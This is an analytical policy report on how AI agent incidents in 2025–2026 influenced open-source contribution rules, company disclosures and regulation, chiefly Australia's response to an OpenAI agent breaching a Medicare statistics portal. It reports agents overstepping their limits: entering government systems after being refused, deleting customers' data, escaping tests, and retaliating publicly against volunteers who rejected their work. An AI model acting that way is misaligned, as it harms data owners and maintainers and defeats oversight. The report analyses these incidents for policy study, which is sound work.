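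Incidents seem to have little effect on the filings. In 1,049 cases, the company had not mentioned the type of risk before the incident, and its next filing or announcement mentioned it in only 99 of them. Most of these 99 incidents began in 2023 or 2024, when Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were adding AI risks to their filings, so some of the new warnings would probably have appeared without the incident. But the next filing may be a quarterly report only weeks later, so the study would miss a company that took a year to react. Companies themselves reported just 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

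Disclosure has still improved. The share of incidents whose type never appeared in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the warnings are often very general, and a match between an incident and a filing shows only that the company mentioned the right kind of risk. In January 2026, Meta warned investors of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". Seven weeks later, staff at Meta exposed company and user data after following an agent's wrong advice. Investors could not have learned from the warning that an agent's advice could lead to a leak inside the company.

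The study also leaves out the companies behind many of the best-known agent incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic were not registered with the SEC, so they had no such filings. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

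## How do platforms and open-source projects turn incidents into rules?

Public companies rarely changed their risk disclosures after an incident, but open-source projects wrote many new rules about AI in 2026. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) tracked 92 files devoted to such rules in popular GitHub projects, 8 created in 2025 and 84 in 2026. The best-documented cases suggest that projects wrote rules mostly because volunteers had too many poor submissions to read, rather than because an AI agent attacked the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh in February 2026. Several projects had written their rules before the attack.

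### Six policies compared

Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, compared the written policies of six organisations. Three are software projects: matplotlib, SymPy (algebra software) and LLVM (tools for building compilers). The others, OpenInfra, the Apache Software Foundation and the Linux Foundation, are foundations that support many projects. Manita and Amari scored each policy on six dimensions:

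- disclosure: whether and how contributors must declare their use of AI;
- responsibility: who answers for AI-generated work, including the work of an agent acting alone;
- human oversight: how thoroughly a person must review and understand the work;
- licensing: how the organisation deals with copyright in AI output;
- enforcement: how maintainers check compliance and what they do about violations;
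- maintainer workload: whether the policy protects reviewers' time.

A policy scores 0 on a dimension it leaves out, 1 if it only acknowledges the issue, and 2 if it makes a recommendation. A requirement scores 3 if it treats agents no differently from people using AI, 4 if it explicitly covers autonomous agents, and 5 if it also includes a way to verify or enforce it. The maximum total is 30.

| Dimension | LLVM | matplotlib | OpenInfra | SymPy | Apache | Linux Foundation |
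|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Responsibility | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human oversight | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Licensing | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Enforcement | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Maintainer workload | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 7 |

The total scores are less informative than the scores in each category. Matplotlib and OpenInfra tie at 18, but matplotlib is strong on enforcement and OpenInfra on disclosure and licensing. Apache and the Linux Foundation score low mainly because they wrote legal guidance and left oversight to their projects. Manita and Amari describe licensing-first and oversight-first policies as solutions to different problems, so it is odd to add the scores up.

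They also seem to have applied their own scale loosely. A 4 or 5 requires explicit coverage of autonomous agents, which they report only LLVM and matplotlib have. Yet OpenInfra has a 5 and two 4s, and Apache and the Linux Foundation each have a 4 for licensing. If OpenInfra's three high scores were 3s, it would have 14 points, well behind matplotlib.

LLVM's score of 5 for oversight is also doubtful. Manita and Amari write that contributors must answer reviewers' questions without consulting the AI. LLVM asks only that they "be able to answer questions about their work", and discourages them from passing reviewers' comments to a language model. In the discussion of the draft, Kleckner's *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, one participant assumed that LLVM intended the stricter rule, but the policy does not include it.

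Manita also proposed an amendment to SymPy's policy that SymPy did not adopt, so he had a stake in one of the scores. He and Amari recommend that independent coders repeat the exercise. They also warn that a higher score would not necessarily have prevented an incident. The scores measure what a written policy covers, not whether maintainers apply it or contributors obey it.

The workload row is probably the most useful. No organisation scored above 2, and none of the six policies limited how many submissions a person or agent could make.

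### Did the attack on Shambaugh make the rules?

Matplotlib already banned autonomous contributions when the agent arrived, according to Manita and Amari. The ban was fairly new. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* for release 3.10.1 told people to be wary of posting AI-written comments and to understand any code that AI had helped them write, but did not mention bots or agents. By 23 February 2026, when Golin (2026) copied the guide's section on AI for another project, it strictly forbade automated posting through bots or agents and threatened to ban anyone who posted this way.

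Matplotlib has since rewritten the section in a friendlier tone. Its current *Contributing guide* describes AI tools as potentially helpful and lists acceptable uses, such as understanding existing code. The guide still banned agents when Manita and Amari quoted it. The attack therefore doesn't seem to have made matplotlib much stricter.

SymPy is a better test, because the same agent sent it code that week. Its maintainers had been discussing poor AI-generated submissions since October 2025 and adopted a policy weeks before the agent's submission. After the incident, someone on the mailing list pointed out that the policy relied on a person being responsible, but "in the agent case no human will be held accountable".

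On 13 February Manita proposed an explicit restriction on autonomous agents. He also wanted the template for pull requests (proposed code changes) to include a checkbox confirming human verification. The proposal closed on 9 March without entering the policy, and the issue he had opened about the gap was still unresolved on 7 May.

The checkbox might not have achieved much, because an agent that skips the pull request template also skips the checkbox. Meurer (2026), in *PR descriptions being deleted*, suspected that most missing templates were due to people opening pull requests with an AI agent instead of the website. When Ernest (2026), in *AI-assisted SymPy audit*, offered bugs that AI had found and people had verified, the SymPy maintainer Jason Moore replied on 30 June that the project accepts bug reports however people discover the bugs, but expects human communication.

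Publicity did influence LLVM's policy. Manita and Amari trace it to one pull request that drew a lot of attention on Hacker News, not to an agent attacking anyone. According to the Linux news site It's FOSS, LLVM maintainer Reid Kleckner then drafted a policy that limited newcomers to 150 lines of code, not counting tests. After months of discussion, he replaced the limit with a requirement that a person read and understand everything they submit.

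On 13 January, Kleckner (2026) was still answering comments on the text of LLVM's AI contribution policy in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*. LLVM had adopted the policy by 21 January, three weeks before the attack on Shambaugh. *LLVM project adopts "human in the loop" policy following AI-driven nuisance contributions* (Anderson, 2026) reported that the stated reason was a rise in "nuisance contributions". So one visible case may have started the discussion, but people supported the policy because they kept seeing similar cases.

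During that discussion, one contributor wanted a formal way to approve useful agents, and others replied that LLVM could add exceptions later. LLVM has since allowed one bot, which helps maintain the files that control how the project is built.

### How curl's problem changed

The volume of reports also led curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, to stop paying people who found security flaws. AI had made it easy to submit plausible reports of flaws that did not exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, tried several other remedies first. LWN, another Linux news site, reports that a form asking people to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Public shaming helped a little, but people he banned could open new accounts the next day.

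Curl stopped paying for reports of security flaws on 1 February 2026, ten days before the attack on Shambaugh. In March it returned to HackerOne, a website for submitting such reports, and poor reports stopped being a problem, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). When someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". He may be right, but ending the payments could also have put off careless reporters, and the two changes came too close together to separate their effects.

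By autumn, curl was struggling with good reports instead. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that people had used AI for all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the previous few months, and that the reports were typically accurate but much too long. Many people had urged him to ignore anything made with AI, but he answered that this would leave curl's users exposed to real flaws.

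Curl added two more rules in October. From 26 October, people must report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them. Over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. The other rule limits each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, attributed this limit to a steep rise in AI-aided changes, including some that contributors did not seem to understand themselves.

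The limit on pull requests is the kind of workload protection that Manita and Amari found in none of their six policies. But curl asked for some of the new work. The project joined a free scanning service run by Anthropic, and on 5 November it received a single email listing 45 possible vulnerabilities, 44 of them low severity (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

### Rules that do answer a particular incident

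A few projects did cite the attack on Shambaugh, including NuttX, an operating system for small devices. On 3 February, Matteo Golin had complained to the project about a large number of AI-generated pull requests, in a message quoted by Cedro (2026). On 21 February, he proposed hiding instructions in NuttX's templates that would expose anyone who pasted in AI output unread. He linked to the agent's matplotlib request as one of four examples of the wider problem. Jean (2026) called the idea "a fundamental breach of user trust". Two days later, Golin asked the project to vote on adopting matplotlib's policy almost word for word. The attack may have drawn his attention to that policy, but he was already looking for a solution.

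The link between incident and rule is more direct in a small project called Amsterdam. It added a requirement to its code of conduct that all participation remain "human-directed and accountable", in a change titled *more CoC material to avoid matplotlib-style shenanigans*.

Other projects ban OpenClaw, the program behind the agent, without mentioning the incident. Hora and colleagues found such bans at the Python projects attrs and requests, among others. The attack and Summer Yue's deleted email had already hurt OpenClaw's reputation, as had a security company's count of more than 41,000 copies exposed on the internet. People can easily evade a ban on one product by using another, so the project starship also forbids any other unsupervised agent that runs in an automated loop.

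Companies that sell software to agents' users responded to incidents much more directly than open-source projects did. Replit and Railway both announced product changes soon after agents had deleted their customers' data, and publicly connected the changes to those losses. Each company controlled the product that had failed, so it could fix part of the problem without anyone else's approval. An open-source project has to persuade its volunteers and can't control the agents that strangers send.

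Wikipedia's editors banned an agent called Tom, which had been writing articles on subjects such as AI safety. Tom then published several blog posts complaining about the ban, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. As at matplotlib, volunteers refused an agent's work, and the refusal led to the story that reached the public.

GitHub has acknowledged that the flood of poor contributions is a serious problem and set out plans to help maintainers. Manita and Amari suggest that platforms verify agents' identities and let people report an account as an autonomous agent, which no single project could do on its own.

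| Rule or proposal | Date | Stated reason | Response to a particular agent incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit separates test and live databases | July 2025 | Lemkin's lost data | Yes |
| LLVM requires human review | January 2026 | More nuisance contributions | No |
| curl ends payments for reports | 1 February 2026 | Too many poor reports | No |
| SymPy's proposed restriction on agents | 13 February 2026, never adopted | No rule for agents acting alone | Yes |
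| NuttX's vote on matplotlib's policy | 23 February 2026 | AI-generated pull requests | Partly |
| Railway delays deletions by programs | April 2026 | PocketOS's deleted data | Yes |
| curl handles minor flaws in public | 26 October 2026 | Too many reports, mostly accurate | No |

These cases are not a random sample, and a famous incident can influence people who never mention it. But the broader figures also show little sign of a backlash. Of the 281 policies that Hora and colleagues classified, 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbade it. In their earlier, smaller study, 78% were permissive. Of the 31 changes they found to policy files whose descriptions clearly explained the reason, only three were meant to restrict the use of AI. A search of 2,000 popular projects found AI policies in only 245.

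### Copied rules and unwritten ones

Projects often borrow rules from other projects and sometimes make them stricter. Apache suggested in June 2023 that contributors label AI-generated code "Generated-by". OpenInfra required the label in 2025 and added "Assisted-By" for work in which AI played a smaller part.

SciPy, a library for scientific computing, based its policy on SymPy's. In *Proposal for SciPy to adopt the same AI policy as SymPy*, Jake argued that copying would save a lot of debate. But SciPy's *AI Policy* explicitly bans agents from submitting code on their own, which SymPy's did not, and NumPy's *AI Policy* words the ban identically. A project can therefore fix a gap that another project found, even if that project doesn't fix it.

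Some expectations spread without a written rule. In March 2026, about 85 people joined a video call about Google Summer of Code, a programme that brings newcomers into open source. *GSoC Discussion on how to handle PR generated by AI and spam* (2026), one participant's account, says that everyone complained about low-quality AI-assisted pull requests and that the organiser from Google told them not to accept AI. This was only advice, but it reached people from many projects at once.

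Labelling AI use is partly a norm and partly a rule. Hora and colleagues found that 48.8% of policies require contributors to disclose AI use, 4.6% say they needn't, and the rest give no guidance. Even projects that require disclosure disagree about how to do it, so someone who follows one project's custom can easily break another's rule. RustPython asks for an "Assisted-by" label and forbids "Co-authored-by", which some coding agents add by default. Godot, a game engine, presumes that changes under 15 lines are not substantial code.

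Researchers could test whether labelling has become a norm by counting labels in projects that don't require them. They would have to exclude labels that agents add automatically, since these don't show what contributors consider proper.

Projects agree more about accountability. Kleckner wrote in his proposal that contributors should never have to say "I don't know, an LLM did it", and LLVM treats the contributor as the author whatever tools they used. In Hora and colleagues' sample, 43.4% of policies make a person accountable and 67.3% require a high level of human involvement. But as Shambaugh found, a GitHub account can't always be traced to a person. If nobody takes responsibility for an agent's work, a project can only refuse it.

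### What the rules cost

Beginners may lose the most from having AI write their code. In *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy by disallowing writing code using AI*, Jake suggested requiring first-time contributors to write their own code. His first contribution was a two-word change to the documentation that took him far too long, but it taught him how the project worked. He thought people who gave such a task to an agent would learn nothing.

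Others objected that AI can also help newcomers find their way around the code. One maintainer pointed out that many valuable contributors turn up only once, to fix a problem they have run into, and might have to redo finished work under such a rule. LLVM's solution seems better. It bans AI on tasks reserved for beginners to keep them available for learning, but lets newcomers use AI elsewhere.

Rules against AI-written communication can shut out people who don't write English well. Hora and colleagues found that 27.8% of policies prohibit such communication and 13.9% explicitly permit it. In November 2025, Daiki Takahashi told SymPy's mailing list that they used a language model to translate all their GitHub posts, in a message quoted by haru-44 (2025). SciPy and NumPy now make an exception for translation and grammar. When someone raised a similar objection at NuttX, Golin replied that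 help with writing was fair, but that an agent submitting requests by itself was not.

Bans also encourage people to hide their agents. The best evidence is curl's disclosure form, because people stopped admitting that they had used AI within a few reports. Matplotlib's ban worked on MJ Rathbun partly because the agent had not hidden what it was. Some projects write instructions for agents. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, tell any fully autonomous agent to stop and to remove the project from its list of targets. This may work on an agent that reads the instructions and obeys them, but someone in the SciPy discussion said that contributors who read the guidelines "were never a problem".

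The volunteers whom the rules are supposed to protect do most of the enforcement. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against poor AI-generated work, and about seven in ten involved closing pull requests or banning users, which requires someone to look at each case first. In January, FreeRADIUS, a project for controlling access to networks, began banning people who submit untested AI code because there was not enough time to review it, according to DeKok's *Policy on AI Agents* (2026). LLVM gives its maintainers a standard reply to paste and a label that warns other reviewers, but the maintainers still have to judge each case.

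At SciPy, a colleague thought that Jake was doing most of this sorting himself and that it was wearing him out. The colleague suggested a rota, or a bot to close requests that lack an AI disclosure, and admitted that using a bot would be ironic. Curl's limit of two open requests is easier to enforce because nobody has to work out who or what wrote the code, but it slows down careful contributors as much as careless ones.

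## When does an incident lead to regulation?

Curl's maintainers could limit pull requests as soon as they agreed among themselves. A government usually has to draft a bill and get it through a parliament, so few incidents change a law or official policy. In Xiao and colleagues' sample, only about 5% did. Political scientists who study such cases have found that an incident more often helps a proposal that somebody has already written, and rarely supplies the idea for a law.

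### Focusing events and the three streams

Thomas Birkland gave "focusing event" its usual definition in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, and it does harm or suggests that greater harm could follow. The harm falls mainly on one place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at about the same time. The timing matters because companies and officials normally know about problems before outsiders do and can keep quiet about them. When a tanker spills oil on a beach, environmental groups can demand changes before the oil company has prepared its account.

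John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why some of these events lead to laws and others don't. He described three streams that mostly run independently of each other:

- the problem stream: conditions that people think the government should do something about, often because of a disaster, a complaint or a worrying statistic;
- the policy stream: proposals that officials, academics and lobbyists draft and revise, sometimes for many years;
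- the politics stream: elections, changes of government, the public mood and pressure from organised interests.

A law becomes likely when the three come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so a proposal that isn't ready usually misses its chance. Kingdon also found that a disaster seldom puts an issue on the agenda by itself. It tends to reinforce a worry people already had.

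The US Congress had been arguing since the 1970s about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The spill made further delay hard to defend, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

People who already favour a policy look for problems that would justify it. Kingdon described how supporters of public transport promoted it as an answer to traffic, then to pollution, then to energy shortages. A proposal that passes after an incident may therefore have little to do with what went wrong.

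The theory is easy to apply in hindsight because almost every law has some earlier proposal behind it. Comparing a government's plans before and after an incident is a fairer test, and Australia published enough in 2026 to make that possible.

### How news of the Medicare breach reached the government

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. On 19 June 2026, the agent got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

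Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
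| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 9 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 5 |
| 10 November | The government releases its review's recommendations | 47 |

The first gap exists because OpenAI did not notice the breach when it happened. The company found it in a review of billions of past agent runs, which it began after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI may have found the breach before 12 August, which would make the first gap shorter and the second longer.

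The 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew by then. It sent its warning at 2.42 am to an email address where the public reports security flaws. Services Australia found the email a day and a half later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Four more days passed before the news reached the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator, so the government was responsible for a good part of the last delay.

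The recommendations came 61 days after the email, which is fast for a government review. OpenAI had taken 83 days to get from the breach to the email.

The breach meets most of Birkland's conditions, but policymakers and the public did not learn of it at the same time. OpenAI knew at least 43 days before the public did, and the Prime Minister's office had five days to prepare. In the tabled messages, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach first. The government announced it first, so Australians heard about the hack, a new taskforce and official reassurance all at once. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026) quotes Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, calling the impact "relatively minor".

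The story still dominated the Australian news. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) attributes this partly to Medicare's place in Australian life, since it holds medical information about most residents. People reacted to the medical information the agent might have reached rather than to the statistics it did reach. Kasperson and colleagues would call this signal value.

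Accounts differ on how many government sites the agent breached. Marles said its activity on three sites other than Medicare's appeared "entirely normal", but a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), described the Medicare breach as one of at least four breaches of Australian government websites.

### What the government promised

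The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a rapid review with several security agencies. Its *Terms of Reference*, dated 24 September, covered how companies should report incidents, how agencies should pass on the news, and whether existing offences and penalties were adequate. On 10 November the government released 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the most important:

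- The government should consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents by a deadline, including "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents".
- It should explore ways to encourage companies to report incidents and near misses promptly, such as legal protection for those that do. Australia already limits how the government can use some of what companies tell it about cyberattacks.
- Government departments should consider new criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, and a separate "failure to prevent" offence.

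The word "consider" matters. A government can accept a recommendation to consider something, consider it, and then do nothing.

Ministers went further at the press conference and announced a dedicated AI safety regulator with power to impose "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Developers would have to maintain security throughout development, manage serious risks, publish their safety plans and notify the government quickly of incidents. They would also have to allow outside evaluation of their models by Australia's AI Safety Institute. The government plans to introduce a bill containing these duties in 2027.

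A "failure to prevent" offence would make a company guilty if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Australia already has an offence of this type for companies whose staff bribe foreign officials. Hacking laws depend on intent, a problem that Paul Ohm described to the US Senate. Under a "failure to prevent" offence, prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company wanted the agent to break in. They would still have to show harm, and Albanese had told an interviewer that there was no evidence of any. When a reporter asked him whether the June breach would have violated the new laws, he did not answer directly. Australia may well respond to the breach by creating an offence that would not have covered it.

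The government withheld the review's findings. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, which is plausible for a report on weaknesses in government systems. Marles said the report had found Australia's cyber security protections to be really good. That is hard to reconcile with a warning that went unread for a day and a half. Two years earlier, Australia's audit office had also found Services Australia unprepared for a significant cyber incident, according to the Australian Computer Society's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). Marles may have been talking about other agencies, but the public can't check that without the report.

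The responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, asked for one remedy that needed no new law, which was to move the old portal's data to the government's newer, better-protected platform.

### Was the law coming anyway?

Australia had been planning a law on AI for months before anyone in government knew about the breach. The government changed direction between April and July. Its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026), from about April, promised that established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI's risks. On 15 July, Albanese announced a set of Australian Standards for AI and a new Office of AI. *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the government expected to legislate the standards early in 2027.

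The breach did not speed up the law. The government was aiming for early 2027 in July and still aiming for 2027 in November. This is a little different from the Exxon Valdez case, in which a stalled proposal finally advanced.

The plan's contents did change between July and November. In July, it mostly covered data centres and copyright. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists requirements on power, grid connections, energy efficiency and water. The government promised to later outline its priorities for consumer safety. By November, the plan included a safety regulator, compulsory incident reports and independent testing of models. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* calls these measures the government's response to the June incident.

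That is probably right about the reporting duty, since the government's main complaint was that OpenAI had told it late. Australia's new rules, which make firms disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, also provided a model for such a duty. After the breach, experts told Reuters that the government might extend the idea to AI companies whose products carry out an intrusion.

It is less clear that the Medicare breach produced the other safety duties. A safety chapter might have appeared in the bill without it, though perhaps with fewer penalties. The Hugging Face breach had already made headlines in July, and parliament set up an inquiry into AI in August. The duty to publish safety plans resembles existing law in California. Even before the Medicare breach, 64% of Australians in a June Lowy Institute poll thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, according to Pearlman.

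Another decision shows how easily an incident can get credit for a policy. On 21 September Australia joined more than 20 other countries in backing a call for control of the most advanced AI models. Pearlman writes that the government "seized on the breach" to strengthen its case for joining. But the Prime Minister's office had learned of the breach only two days before the decision, and the public learned of it three days after the decision. Public anger cannot have caused the decision, though it may have made the decision easier to defend.

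Others also used the period after the breach to push for policy changes. In October the parliamentary inquiry cited the breach in a letter recommending that independent experts be placed inside leading AI companies. The letter also recommended a review of copyright, which was unrelated to the breach, as Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports. A state politician who chairs an inquiry into data centres argued that planners should consider AI's social harms before approving more data centres. The parliamentary inquiry's final report, in late November, made more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

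Almost nobody with power opposed the reporting duty. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company would support one. Kingdon's three streams had therefore come together by November, but they had produced only a promise, and the bill could still lose its stricter parts before it becomes law.

### Why other governments reacted differently

The White House responded to the same events with voluntary measures. After returning to office in 2025, Donald Trump had largely dismantled Joe Biden's AI safeguards and focused on removing barriers to development (O'Flaherty, 2026). In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The safety measures he announced in September 2026 depend on the companies' goodwill, and no federal law yet requires AI companies to report incidents like the Medicare breach.

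The main obstacle was in what Kingdon calls the politics stream, where one president's priorities can outweigh a national mood, especially when few voters put AI among their top issues. Public opinion does not explain the difference, since majorities in both American parties favour stricter rules. Proposals were also available, because several states had already passed laws that Congress could copy.

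Agencies that already have legal powers can act without a policy window. The Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry without waiting for Congress. Alabama began an official investigation after models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta attacked outside systems, according to OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*. The entry's AI-generated summary gives no details of the investigation, so its legal basis and scope are unclear. Agencies can start such investigations within days, but they can only enforce existing laws.

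Two British parliamentary committees called for legislation, for different reasons. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a single, independent oversight body with a basis in law. O'Flaherty's article about "rogue" agents mentions this proposal, but the committee was responding to issues such as deepfakes and the misuse of biometric data, not to agent incidents. Such incidents can still help existing proposals like this one.

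The other committee did respond to agents. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, argues that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that agents that break out of test environments and get into government systems have damaged that trust. It lists the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of a "power to stop" among the gaps in British law. The committee can't make law, and the government must reply to the report but can reject it.

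The European Union's AI Act already required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice that OpenAI signed adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. In 2026, the question for the EU was whether its existing rules fitted what agents were doing.

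### Would the existing laws have covered the Medicare breach?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
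- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

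On the public evidence, OpenAI would not have had to report the Medicare breach under SB 53, because the breach meets none of the law's four tests. The agent injured nobody, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent got around a website's restrictions rather than deceiving OpenAI.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, but it does not take effect until January 2027. Its final version takes its definition of an incident largely from California's, so it would probably not have covered the breach either. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It counted as an incident a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A lawyer could reasonably have argued that the Medicare breach qualified. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law closer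 to California's.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect in January 2027 and includes a duty to report. It is the same kind of law, so the result would probably be the same. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any state. An audit might be more useful than a reporting deadline in a case like this, because an auditor could ask why a company took weeks to notice what its agents were doing.

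| Rule | Would it cover the breach? | Deadline, counting from 12 August | Who would receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Almost certainly not | 27 August | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, if it had been in force | Probably not | 15 August | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice | Arguably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | The EU's AI Office |
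| Australia's proposed duty | Yes, as recommended | Not yet set | The Australian government |

Tighter deadlines would not ensure that the victim is told, as the last column shows. If SB 53 had covered the breach, OpenAI would have told emergency officials in California, but the law does not require those officials to tell the victim. They may share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the list doesn't include foreign governments. A company could therefore comply fully while Services Australia remained unaware that an agent had been in its portal. A duty to notify the victim directly would have helped more than a tighter deadline.

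A reporting deadline also starts only when a company discovers the incident. OpenAI is first known to have noticed something on 12 August, 54 days after the breach. If it had told the Australian government within 72 hours, the warning would have arrived by 15 August, 57 days after the breach instead of 83. A reporting duty alone can discourage companies from looking for incidents, since a company that never reviews old agent runs has nothing to report. This is a good reason for Australia to combine reporting with duties to control and monitor agents, and with legal protection for companies that report near misses.

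Unlike SB 53, the Australian recommendation is too broad, because "misaligned behaviour" could mean almost anything an agent does against instructions. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, so if one run in a million involved some small disobedience, the company would have thousands of reports to file. A regulator could receive too many accurate reports of minor problems, as curl's maintainers did. The regulator could set a threshold between the two, such as any unauthorised access to someone else's system, which would cover the Medicare breach without requiring anyone to be hurt.

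### The case against laws made after scandals

The legal scholar Roberta Romano is the best-known critic of such laws. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she examined the law that Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. President George W. Bush signed it 35 days after WorldCom revealed its fraud. Romano found that the available studies gave little support to several of its main requirements, such as the ban on auditors selling certain other services to the companies they audit. She also found that reformers had wanted these requirements for years, and that the scandals gave them the chance to get them passed.

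Her argument uses Kingdon's finding as a criticism. If an incident mainly helps proposals that already exist, the law that follows will reflect what its supporters wanted before the incident, whether or not the law would have prevented the incident. The copyright recommendation in Australia is a mild example.

Scandals also direct attention to whatever is most vivid. In the early 1960s, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. A US government reviewer had refused to approve the drug, and most of the affected babies were born in other countries. Congress responded in 1962 with a law best known for making drug companies prove that their products work. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, but it was dangerous, and American law already required evidence of safety. The bill's sponsor, Estes Kefauver, had begun by investigating high drug prices.

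In the Medicare case, the most vivid detail was that an AI kept trying after it was refused. The outdated portal and the inbox that staff checked once a day were less newsworthy, although they would be just as much of a problem if the next intruder were a person.

Penalties written in anger may also be mostly symbolic. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argued that the companies are so wealthy that it is almost impossible to fine them enough, and wanted the people in charge to face criminal liability. But a criminal law can also be symbolic if prosecutors can't prove harm or the people responsible live in another country.

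The usual reply is that without a disaster, no new law would pass. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. Its maker had not tested whether the solvent was poisonous, and no law required it to. Officials could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. A bill to strengthen drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933, and it passed the year after the deaths. In a 2012 article on financial reform, written partly in answer to Romano, the legal scholar John Coffee argued more generally that industries are organised and always attentive, while the public is attentive only after a crash. He concluded that reformers therefore have to act when they can and accept an imperfect law.

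Governments can evidently regulate AI without a disaster happening first. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and California and New York passed their laws in 2025, all before the agent incidents of 2026. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in the same month as the Hugging Face breach, but the legislature had probably already passed the bill, since its main session normally ends in May.

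An incident can show legislators a risk they hadn't considered, as well as give them a reason to act. The state laws passed without a major incident to prompt them define a reportable incident so narrowly that an AI agent could break into a foreign government's website without meeting the definition. Pressure from industry probably explains some of this. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and New York's legislature accepted a narrower definition than the one it had first passed. But legislators in 2025 were also thinking mainly about weapons and mass casualties, and few of them had any reason to imagine an agent getting into a statistics portal.

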